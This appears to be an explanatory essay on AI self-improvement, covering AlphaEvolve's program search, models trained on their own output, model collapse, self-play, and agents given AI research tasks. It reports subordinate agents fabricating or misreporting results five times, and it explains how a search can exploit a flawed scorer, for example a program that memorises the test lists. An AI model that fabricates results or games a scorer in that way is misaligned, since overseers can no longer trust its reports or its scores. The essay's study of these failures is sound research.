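Jeremy Howard, who worked on early language models in 2018 and teaches a widely used machine learning course, holds that language models recombine what they have learned but do not leave their training distribution. In a March 2026 podcast interview, he said that they are very good at recombination, and that nobody knows how far it can go because the training distribution is so large. He said they fail abruptly outside that distribution. He reports seeing this several times a day in his own research, when a model goes from very clever to missing the most basic premise. When he asks for a design for something new, he gets one for something old that looks similar on the surface. He explains this by analogy with curve fitting.

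Howard's main example is a compiler for the programming language C that Anthropic had Claude write in another language, Rust. People had described it as independent work because Claude had no access to existing compilers while writing it. Howard replies that the training data contained many such compilers, so Claude only had to interpolate between known compilers and known Rust programs. He adds that Claude's compiler repeats an unusual design choice from LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and that LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers that choice a mistake.

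Even if all of this is true, recombining existing ideas may still solve many research problems. Many inventions combine a few existing ideas, which would explain why several groups often solve an old problem at almost the same time, soon after the last missing idea appears. A model trained on nearly everything written is well placed to find such combinations, even if it never supplies a missing idea. Astra's result on the soficity problem, an open question about infinite groups, is an example. Scientific American reports that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

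However, if the training distribution includes every recombination of everything anyone has written, it is hard to say what lies outside it. If problems are classed as inside the distribution when a model solves them and outside when it fails, the explanation fits any result and can't predict which problems a model will solve. Some of the failures Howard sees may also have a simpler cause, which is that the model lacks information a researcher has, such as which approaches have already failed and what the project is for. Without that information, the model may give a sensible answer to a different question.

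To test Howard's view fairly, someone has to say in advance which problems require new ideas. Bloom came close to doing this when he chose the 68 conjectures, because he expected that a solution to any of them would very probably contain important new ideas. In the same interview, Howard said that, according to mathematicians he had talked to, AI had solved Erdős problems by combining closely related results. Bloom says much the same about many of the earlier solutions, which were to obscure problems and used straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But he makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, and the 17 solutions since August came from a list he had chosen to exclude easy cases.

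Mathematicians do not yet know how new these solutions are, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everyone had missed. If most of the 17 solutions turn out to be tweaks, Howard's description of the models would still hold. But it would also mean that experts who had worked on these problems for decades were wrong about what solving them required, and experts could be wrong about what AI research requires in the same way.

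The small-model study and the findings of Yue and colleagues fit Howard's view more easily than the results on ARC-AGI-3 and the Erdős problems do. However, the games and conjectures all had a definite test of success, whereas Howard complains about design work in which part of the job is to find out what the problem is. Litt says that in his own research, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model came up with some of the October questions itself, because these were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to show some research taste, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers.

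## AlphaEvolve: language models searching for better programs

Much of the engineering behind an AI model has a definite test of success, as the games and conjectures did. For example, engineers can check whether a program multiplies matrices correctly and time how long it takes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses such tests to turn a language model's suggestions into better programs. Google has used some of these programs to train Gemini, the family of models that makes the suggestions, so AlphaEvolve is a well-documented case of models improving their successors.

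### The search loop

A person first supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also supplies the scorer, which runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a program from an archive of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
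2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material, such as equations or papers.
3. A language model proposes an edit, giving the lines to replace and the new lines.
4. The scorer runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates cost little.
5. The edited program enters the archive with its score, and the loop starts again.

The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones. A few thousand suggestions were typically enough. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions and could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines.

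If the system always edited the highest-scoring program, it could get stuck on a design that can't be improved further. The archive therefore keeps good programs of different kinds, because a lower-scoring design can lead to a better program later.

The model does not learn during the search, so all the progress is in the archive. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a mathematics paper that uses an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, points out that the model's weights stay the same throughout.

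### How small edits add up

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run. Of every thousand edits a model proposes, 999 are useless or harmful and one cuts the running time by 1%. On its own, this model would be a bad programmer, but the scorer rejects the 999 failures, so the next thousand proposals start from a program that takes 99 seconds. After 100,000 proposals, the search has found about 100 improvements, and the program takes 100 × 0.99^100, or about 37 seconds.

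To reach the same program in one attempt, the model would have to make all 100 improvements at once. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance of getting them all together is one in 10^300, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. Selection makes the program reachable because the search can find the improvements one at a time and keep each one.

This matters for the dispute about interpolation because each edit can be an ordinary change of a kind that appears many times in the model's training data, yet after a hundred rounds the program may be unlike anything in those data, since each edit builds on all the earlier ones. The model still needs its knowledge of ordinary programming, because random changes to a program's text nearly always break it. That knowledge makes it possible for one edit in a thousand to succeed, and the scorer identifies the one that does.

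To test whether building on earlier results helps, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time. The results were clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and sphere packing. Using only a small model also gave worse results on matrix multiplication, so the quality of the proposals matters even with selection.

The toy example is too optimistic because improvements usually become harder to find. If each improvement takes 10% more proposals than the one before, the first 100,000 proposals yield about 25 improvements instead of 100, and the program still takes 78 seconds. The next 100,000 yield only about 7 more. The search also needs useful intermediate steps. If a new design needs twenty changes before it helps, and each change alone makes the program worse, the search will probably miss it.

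### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is an example of small edits adding up. The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method that used fewer multiplications, worked for ordinary numbers and could be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48, for matrices of complex numbers.

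AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for multiplication methods, which began as a standard gradient-descent procedure. Fifteen rounds of edits introduced, among other things, a different optimiser, random noise to encourage exploration, and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. Machine-learning engineers know all these techniques, and the model had surely seen them in training. But the multiplication method the edited program found was new, so it can't have been in the training data.

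The saving is small. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the number of steps needed to multiply two N×N matrices now grows roughly as N^2.792, compared with about N^2.807 for Strassen's method. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, that would mean about 10% fewer multiplications.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were tiny. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres around a central one, where the record had been 592. According to Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, in March 2026 it raised the lower bounds for five Ramsey numbers, which concern unavoidable patterns in networks, by one each. One would expect small gains near a limit, where most of the remaining edits don't help. Other people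 can check these constructions, so they are firmer evidence than Google's figures about its own infrastructure.

### Faster training for Gemini

The improvement to Gemini's training came from a separate search. Chips multiply large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve edited the rule that chooses the tile size, and the scorer timed each version on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The researchers used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on shapes outside the search.

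This *kernel*, a low-level program that runs on the chip, was 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one human experts had designed. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

The search may have saved more in engineering time. Novikov and colleagues report that it took days instead of several months of dedicated work, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the figure as weeks instead of months.

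Another search improved the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine wastes capacity if it runs out of memory while many of its processors are idle. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 cores and 40 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.2 and scores −2.4. A machine with 20 cores and 20 gigabytes free has c = 0.1 and m = 0.4, and scores −4.75. The job goes to the first machine, because on the second it would use up memory much faster than cores. Google reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity worldwide on average. Any programmer could have written this one-line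 formula, but finding it took a search with a realistic simulator.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, a central calculation in Transformers, by 32% for one deployed model. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future TPU, but Google's standard design software later found the same change independently.

### Successors by late 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs, so it now contributes to the chip design loop as well as the software loop. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in fast memory, in two days instead of months. In July 2026 Google made it available to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that one customer, the payments company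 Klarna, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after testing nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. These examples come from Google and its customers, who had reason to publicise successes but not failed searches.

The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 test problems.

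Two projects from autumn 2026 applied the approach to programs for quantum computers. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* describes an October study in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrote circuit designs and an automatic scorer checked them and estimated the resources they would need. In seven of eight tasks, Claude's designs needed fewer quantum bits and fewer operations than the best published ones. In early experiments it tended to favor well-known approaches, so the researchers made it develop several approaches in parallel and occasionally prompted it to search more broadly. That tendency fits Jeremy Howard's description of models as drawn to what they already know, but the study also suggests that a better search procedure can partly offset it.

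Google DeepMind's November project used AI agents to improve quantum programs too large to test on any existing computer. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) explains that the agents had to prove in Lean that each program was correct and what computing resources it would need. They improved one arithmetic routine by a factor of 290 and a simulation for nuclear fusion by a factor of about 11. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that several teams of agents worked on each problem and exchanged ideas at a virtual conference every four hours. The human researchers credit the results to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and their design of the agent teams, as well as to the models.

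### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic runs a similar search every time it releases a model. It asks Claude to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

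These are the company's own figures, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a speed-up of real training. The result depends heavily on how much of the starting code's running time is unnecessary. If 98% is unnecessary, the code can be made up to 50 times faster, but if only 20% is, it can be made at most 1.25 times faster. Google's experts had already optimised the Gemini kernel, which helps explain why AlphaEvolve gained only 23% there.

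The comparison between models is more informative because they worked on the same task. In eleven months Claude went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a working day to far above it. However, the human figure covers only a few hours, so we can't tell how far a team would get in several weeks. Anthropic also fixed the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the task doesn't test whether Claude would have chosen a worthwhile goal.

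### Cheap and faithful scorers

All these results depend on a scorer that needs little enough computing to run thousands of times. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate, 5,000 candidates take 500,000 hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 machines. But suppose a lab scored each idea by training a leading model for three months. Scoring a thousand ideas would take 250 years one after another, and running them in parallel would need a thousand times the computing power. Labs therefore score such ideas on small models, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

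The scorer must also measure what people want. Suppose it always times sorting programs on the same ten lists. A program that stores the ten sorted lists and prints them will get an excellent score without being able to sort anything else. A long search is likely to find such flaws. If one proposal in 50,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer, a search of 100,000 proposals has an 86% chance of producing at least one that does, and selection will then favour that program.

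Google's researchers guarded against this by restricting what the search could change. The Gemini search could change only the choice of tiles, not the multiplication itself, so a bad rule could slow the kernel without making its output wrong. The scheduling rule ranked only machines that could already run the job. For the attention kernel, the scorer compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The Lean proofs in the November quantum project offer stronger protection than the October study's sampled tests, which can miss rare errors.

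Writing a good scorer can be a research project. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards before the search led to valid solutions. Some of the human judgement therefore moves from writing the program to defining what makes one program better than another.

Using another language model as the checker avoids this work, but the results are much less reliable. Google DeepMind's Aletheia does this for mathematics. One component proposes a proof, another looks for errors and a third revises the proof. When the team tried it on 700 open Erdős problems in December 2025, only 6.5% of its answers were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. Newer models do better at mathematics, but a search can only build on an improvement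 if the checker detects it, and many questions in AI research have no simple test.

### What a 1% saving does for the next round

AlphaEvolve improved the next Gemini model's training, which is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. But a faster kernel doesn't make the model more intelligent. If training takes 90 days, a 1% saving means the same model is ready about 22 hours earlier. Google could instead train for the full 90 days, which would be like having about 1% more computing power.

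Suppose, generously, that AlphaEvolve's next saving grows in proportion to this benefit. The second saving is then 1.01% instead of 1%, the third is slightly larger, and so on. After ten rounds, training takes 90.0% of the original time, compared with 90.4% if every saving had stayed at 1%. Feedback from one round to the next therefore contributes less than half a percentage point over ten rounds, and almost all of the gain comes from repeating the search.

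AlphaEvolve could save more in total by improving many parts of the system. Fifty separate savings of 1% would cut training time by about 40%. But each would need its own scorer, and the savings in any one part can't exceed the time that part takes. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and estimated that feedback takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

They also suggest training the next Gemini on what the search has found, as a more direct way to improve the model's general ability. The new model would then start with knowledge that its predecessor needed thousands of attempts to reach.

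## Training a model on its own output

Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next Gemini on AlphaEvolve's discoveries. More generally, labs could train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. They would have good reason to do this if human writing can't take models far beyond human ability.

### The argument from human data

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote. If an average student wrote a passage, the best prediction is what an average student would write, mistakes included. A larger network may imitate the student more accurately without writing anything better than the student could. The model also learns to imitate experts, but it has no text from anyone far better than the best experts, so writing at that level requires extrapolation. More human text adds little because it covers the same range, much as more points between −1 and 1 did not help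 the network fitted to x².

The argument allows for some superhuman abilities. Groups of people write encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers over months, with many revisions, and a model may learn to produce similar text in one pass. It might also extrapolate slightly beyond the best human writers, then write a training set at that level for its successor.

Each repetition of this step could take much more computation than the last. Suppose each generation is k times as capable as the one before, and needs a network k times as large and k times as much training text. Each word then takes k times as much computation to produce, so the whole training set takes k² times as much. If the lab's computing power grows only k-fold per generation, each generation takes k times as long as the one before. With k = 2, successive generations might take one, two, four and eight years, so there would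 be no explosion. But these exponents are guesses, and better algorithms or faster growth in computing power would change the result.

Text also contains more information than the argument implies. To predict the results table in a physics paper, a model has to predict the outcome of the experiment, which the physicists may not have known in advance. Perfect prediction of human text would therefore require more knowledge than any human has, though it is unclear how much of this knowledge models acquire in practice.

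A more promising approach is to use data that no person wrote. In mathematics, programming and simulated environments, a program can quickly pick out a model's correct answers for the lab to train on. A narrow superhuman system, such as a theorem prover, can also generate data for a general model. These methods might produce superhuman mathematicians long before superhuman scientists, because claims about the physical world take much longer to check. Whether they could produce superhuman AI researchers depends on how much of AI research a computer can check.

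### Learning from slightly harder problems

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tested whether a model can move beyond its training range by learning from its own answers. They trained a small Transformer, with 14 million adjustable numbers, on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits. The digits ran backwards, from last to first, which makes addition easier for a Transformer because each step needs only a small part of the input. Then they repeated a loop:

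1. A program generates 50,000 additions that are one digit longer than any so far.
2. The current model answers them.
3. The researchers add these problems to the training data, with the model's answers in place of the correct ones.
4. They train the model further on all the data so far, including the original correct examples.

After 84 rounds of training on its own output, the model had gone from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. In a similar experiment, a model that had learned to copy strings of up to 10 digits could copy strings of more than 120 digits after about 100 rounds.

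Transformers usually fail when they have to extrapolate from 16-digit numbers to 100-digit numbers in one step. In the loop, the model never has to go more than one digit beyond its training data. By the time it reaches 100-digit numbers, it has already trained on 99-digit ones.

This only works if the short extrapolations are right. The network fitted to x² between −1 and 1 gives 1.4 at x = 1.2, where the correct value is 1.44. If it trains on its own answer, it learns to continue along the same straight line, so it ends up as far from the curve after many short steps as after one long step. Addition works better because the rule for the seventeenth digit is the same as for the sixteenth.

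### Filtering by length and by vote

Harder tasks needed a filter between steps 2 and 3. Without one, the model's performance on addition in the normal digit order collapsed within ten rounds. Its wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded answers noticeably shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, a model that started with numbers of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

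For multiplication, Lee and colleagues also used a majority vote. They trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On 5-by-6-digit problems, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Without any filter, a model trained on 5-digit numbers got 13.7% of 6-by-6-digit problems right after seven rounds. With both filters, the model was almost perfect on problems up to 9-by-9 digits after 31 rounds.

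Voting works because correct answers agree and mistakes usually differ. Suppose five models are each right 80% of the time, independently, each mistake is equally likely to be any of ten wrong answers, and an answer is kept if at least four models agree on it. The vote then keeps the right answer to 74% of the problems and a wrong answer to fewer than one in 100,000. But if the models share a misconception that leads all five to the same wrong answer on 2% of problems, all of those answers pass the vote, and their share rises from 2% of the problems to about 2.7% of the new training data.

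In a maze task, requiring three models to agree worked about as well as having a program check the solutions, so voting can replace such a program on some problems. Voting is riskier with language models trained on largely the same text, because they may share many misconceptions.

### How errors build up

A modest filter can determine whether training a model repeatedly on its own output works or fails. If each round keeps 99% of the correct material correct and nothing removes the errors, about 60% (0.99^50) is still correct after 50 rounds. If each round keeps 95%, only about 8% is still correct. A filter that catches nine out of ten new errors raises the 99% to 99.9%, which leaves about 95% correct after 50 rounds.

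Real errors build up less steadily. Lee and colleagues describe an "error avalanche", in which flawed answers at one length make the model worse at the next, so it produces even more of them. When they inserted errors, the model's accuracy held up to some level of errors and then crashed. It tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after 5. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits, did more damage than random numbers. The model also memorised its wrong answers, and further rounds made it less likely to correct them, although it could often still learn the general rule.

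The successful loops sped up because the more rounds a model had completed, the further it could go beyond its training data. This let the researchers increase the difficulty in larger steps, so getting from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 multiplication took 19 rounds instead of 41. If a model can always go 10% beyond its longest problems, it gets from 16 digits to 100 in about 20 rounds, compared with 84 when adding one digit per round.

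This is a small example of improvement that makes further improvement faster. However, the researchers chose the larger steps by checking the model against correct answers, which a lab wouldn't have for problems nobody can solve. The model also improved at only one skill, and learning to add longer numbers doesn't make it better at designing training methods.

In *Recursive Improvement*, a blog post about the experiment, Kellogg expects similar loops to produce top scores on most benchmarks, because benchmark problems tend to have clear answers and range from easy to hard. But he doubts this amounts to a singularity, because the loop starts from an ability the model already has and pushes it to its limit.

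### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the gradual decline of models when each generation trains on the previous one's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to progressive loss of information about the real data. Suppose a word appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model writes a thousand sentences for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences never learns the word and can't pass it on. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear in the same way.

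*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that model collapse occurs when synthetic data replace real data, but not when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. In the example, the original sentences with the rare word would still be in every later model's training data. The addition experiment also kept its original correct examples throughout.

Accumulation prevents collapse but doesn't guarantee improvement. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model can still be worse than one trained only on real data, because so much of its training data is synthetic. To train a better successor, a lab has to select synthetic data that are better than the model's average output.

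### Zenil's argument

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, developed model collapse into a general argument against an intelligence explosion. Let P be the distribution of real data, Q the distribution of text the current model produces, and α the share of real data in the next training set. The next model then learns to imitate a finite sample from

αP + (1 − α)Q.

Zenil assumes that α falls towards zero as AI systems rely less on people. He argues that the models then lose variety, because each finite sample misses some rare cases, and that their picture of the truth drifts at random, because too little real data remains to correct it. He adds that a model can't gain information about P by processing its own output. The original paper exempts only truths that can be written into a formal environment and checked by running it.

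Zenil has since revised the argument, and the new version is much more cautious. It shows that a vanishing share of real data need not be fatal. If the samples are large enough to ignore chance, each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. Suppose the share of real data is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. After 99 rounds, the remaining error is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 = 1/100

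of what it was at the start. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the original error remains forever. In both cases the share of real data goes to zero, but only in the first does enough real data enter over time.

A simpler reason for doubt, also given in the revised version, is that a model that learns to imitate its own output perfectly doesn't change, so imitation alone gives no direction for improvement. Training has to include some other way to select the outputs worth learning from, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a measurement of a program's speed. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems and a checker discards the wrong answers, its successor can train entirely on correct solutions, even though the first model wrote all of them.

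The argument therefore doesn't apply when there is an outside scorer, and Zenil now says so for chess self-play, theorem proving and program optimisation. He also accepts that computation can bring out information that was only implicit in the data. This would explain why backwards addition worked without any filter, since two million correct examples already contain the rule for adding numbers of any length.

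His remaining objection is that an intelligence explosion needs the scorer to improve too. Chess has fixed rules, but a lab building increasingly general AI needs new tests of what it wants. If models also create these tests, they may optimise for their own mistakes. This is a serious problem for research without fixed measures of success, but the theorems about self-imitation don't show that it is unsolvable.

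### Models that set their own tasks

Lee and colleagues used a program to supply the problems, but a model can also write its own. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write small programs with inputs, and ran them in Python to get the correct outputs. They then trained the same model on three kinds of task: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits some examples. Python checked the answers. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

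The model also earned a reward for setting useful tasks. The reward was the share of its own attempts at the task that failed, or zero if they all failed. With eight attempts, a task that the model solves once earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. This encourages the model to set tasks at the edge of its ability, much as the extra digit did in the addition experiment, and nobody has to define difficulty in advance.

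The researchers tested models of three sizes on existing coding and mathematics problems. The sizes are in billions of adjustable numbers, and the scores are average percentages:

| Size | Code, before | Code, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The models improved most in mathematics, although they had practised only on programs. But some of this gain may come from abilities they already had, a possibility also raised in the dispute about reinforcement learning. A closely related 7-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to follow instructions scored 37.0 in mathematics without any self-play, close to the 39.1 in the table.

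Larger models gained more overall. On tasks like the ones they practised, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger models kept improving. Zhao and colleagues' results are some evidence that a better model gains more from the same loop, which an intelligence explosion would require, but three sizes are too few to show how far the trend continues.

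"Zero data" refers only to this stage, because the models had already been pre-trained on human text and code. Cowsik and Dolev (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed that pre-training too. They started with two untrained networks, one that writes programs and one that learns to predict their output. With more compute, the second network got predictably better on natural data, which neither network had been trained on. They present this as a proof of concept, and it doesn't show that such training could replace human text.

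Many methods that followed Absolute Zero reintroduce outside material. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE, which writes questions and answers from existing documents. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), uses some labelled examples. Agent0 gives the model tools and treats the majority answer as correct, so, like other voting methods, it is vulnerable to errors shared across answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information and reports that they match or exceed strong agents trained on human-prepared questions.

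Other projects apply self-play to tasks with no simple way to check the output. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the usual pair of challenger and solver. *G-Zero* (2026), which deals with open-ended writing, warns that strict filtering is still essential to avoid collapse. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that language tasks often have no reliable automatic check, which makes it hard to maintain data quality and keep training stable.

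Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) claim in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. Their main evidence is studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models revised their own answers. The gains stopped after a few revisions, and without outside feedback the answers often got worse. Those models had no scorer, so their failure fits Zenil's revised argument, but we can't infer from it where a loop like Absolute Zero, with a reliable scorer and a larger model, would level off.

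## AI agents given real AI research to do

Program search and self-play begin after someone has decided what to improve and how to score it. In a research project, these decisions are part of the work. A project has roughly five stages. Suppose a lab's new model loses track of details in long documents:

- *Choosing a question:* a researcher decides that the fault is worth a week's work and that the training data are the likeliest cause.
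- *Designing an experiment:* she plans to train two small models that differ only in how many long documents they see, and picks a test for comparing them.
- *Engineering:* she writes the code that prepares the data and trains the models.
- *Running the experiment:* she launches the training, watches for crashes and restarts whatever fails.
- *Judging the result:* she decides whether a difference of two points is real, whether it would hold for a large model, and what to try next.

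Engineering and running experiments rarely require more than known methods, because most of the code resembles existing code and most crashes have happened to someone before. Designing an experiment usually means adapting a familiar kind of comparison, though an unusual question may need a new kind of test. Choosing questions and judging results are often hard mainly for reasons other than novelty. A researcher can pick a well-known question, use textbook statistics and still be wrong about whether the question matters or the result is real. She has to predict how untried things will turn out, and some of those predictions go further beyond past experience than others.

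### Two unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI research supply a fixed measure to improve, so they leave out the first stage and much of the last. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a more open task to agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a command line and a web browser, to work through long tasks. The researchers took one central question from each of two papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. An agent worked on each question, and scientists who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions well, then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

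The first question was whether one can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as clinical or financial records, has become less accurate on new data. The detector has to work without the correct answers for the new data, and it should ignore changes that don't reduce accuracy. The agents received these broad questions but had to choose which hypotheses to pursue, design the experiments and decide when the evidence was good enough.

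Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and full internet access. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

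The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits got a 2 and the paper on the detector got a 1.

The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand, and quickly drew conclusions. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper claiming that the model's internal workings offer no useful signal for a detector. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

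The agents could also consult AI reviewers. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with better data, since both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also forgot instructions as the days went by, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

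The AI reviewer recognised weak work that the agents couldn't improve, but this doesn't show that it could train better researchers. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. More encouragingly, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked their findings. Subsidiary agents did make up or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

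The researchers repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real data set in which conditions had changed over time or between places, but otherwise it failed in similar ways. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate properly.

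Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could answer half of all such questions, they would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The logs are more informative than the scores because the same mistakes appear in every run. Even so, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had no option to give up, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

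The standard was also high, because a NeurIPS paper has to contribute something new. A lab may gain a lot from small improvements that no conference would publish. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. They couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

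### The same model with a fixed measure

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when people chose the problem and the measure of success. In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked it to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and making claims that a source doesn't support. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. They could read and build on each other's results.

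The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a method raises a model's score on a test from 0.6 to 0.8, it has closed half the gap to 1. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed. With two tests, a method that closes 64% of the gap on one and 1% on the other has an ordinary average of 32.5%, but a geometric mean of only √(0.64 × 0.01), or 8%. A method has to help on every test to score well, so an agent gains little by exploiting the quirks of one. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

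The agents reduced all ten faults. The top-scoring methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that only exploited the scorer would probably have failed both checks.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same tests. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents overtook it after 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

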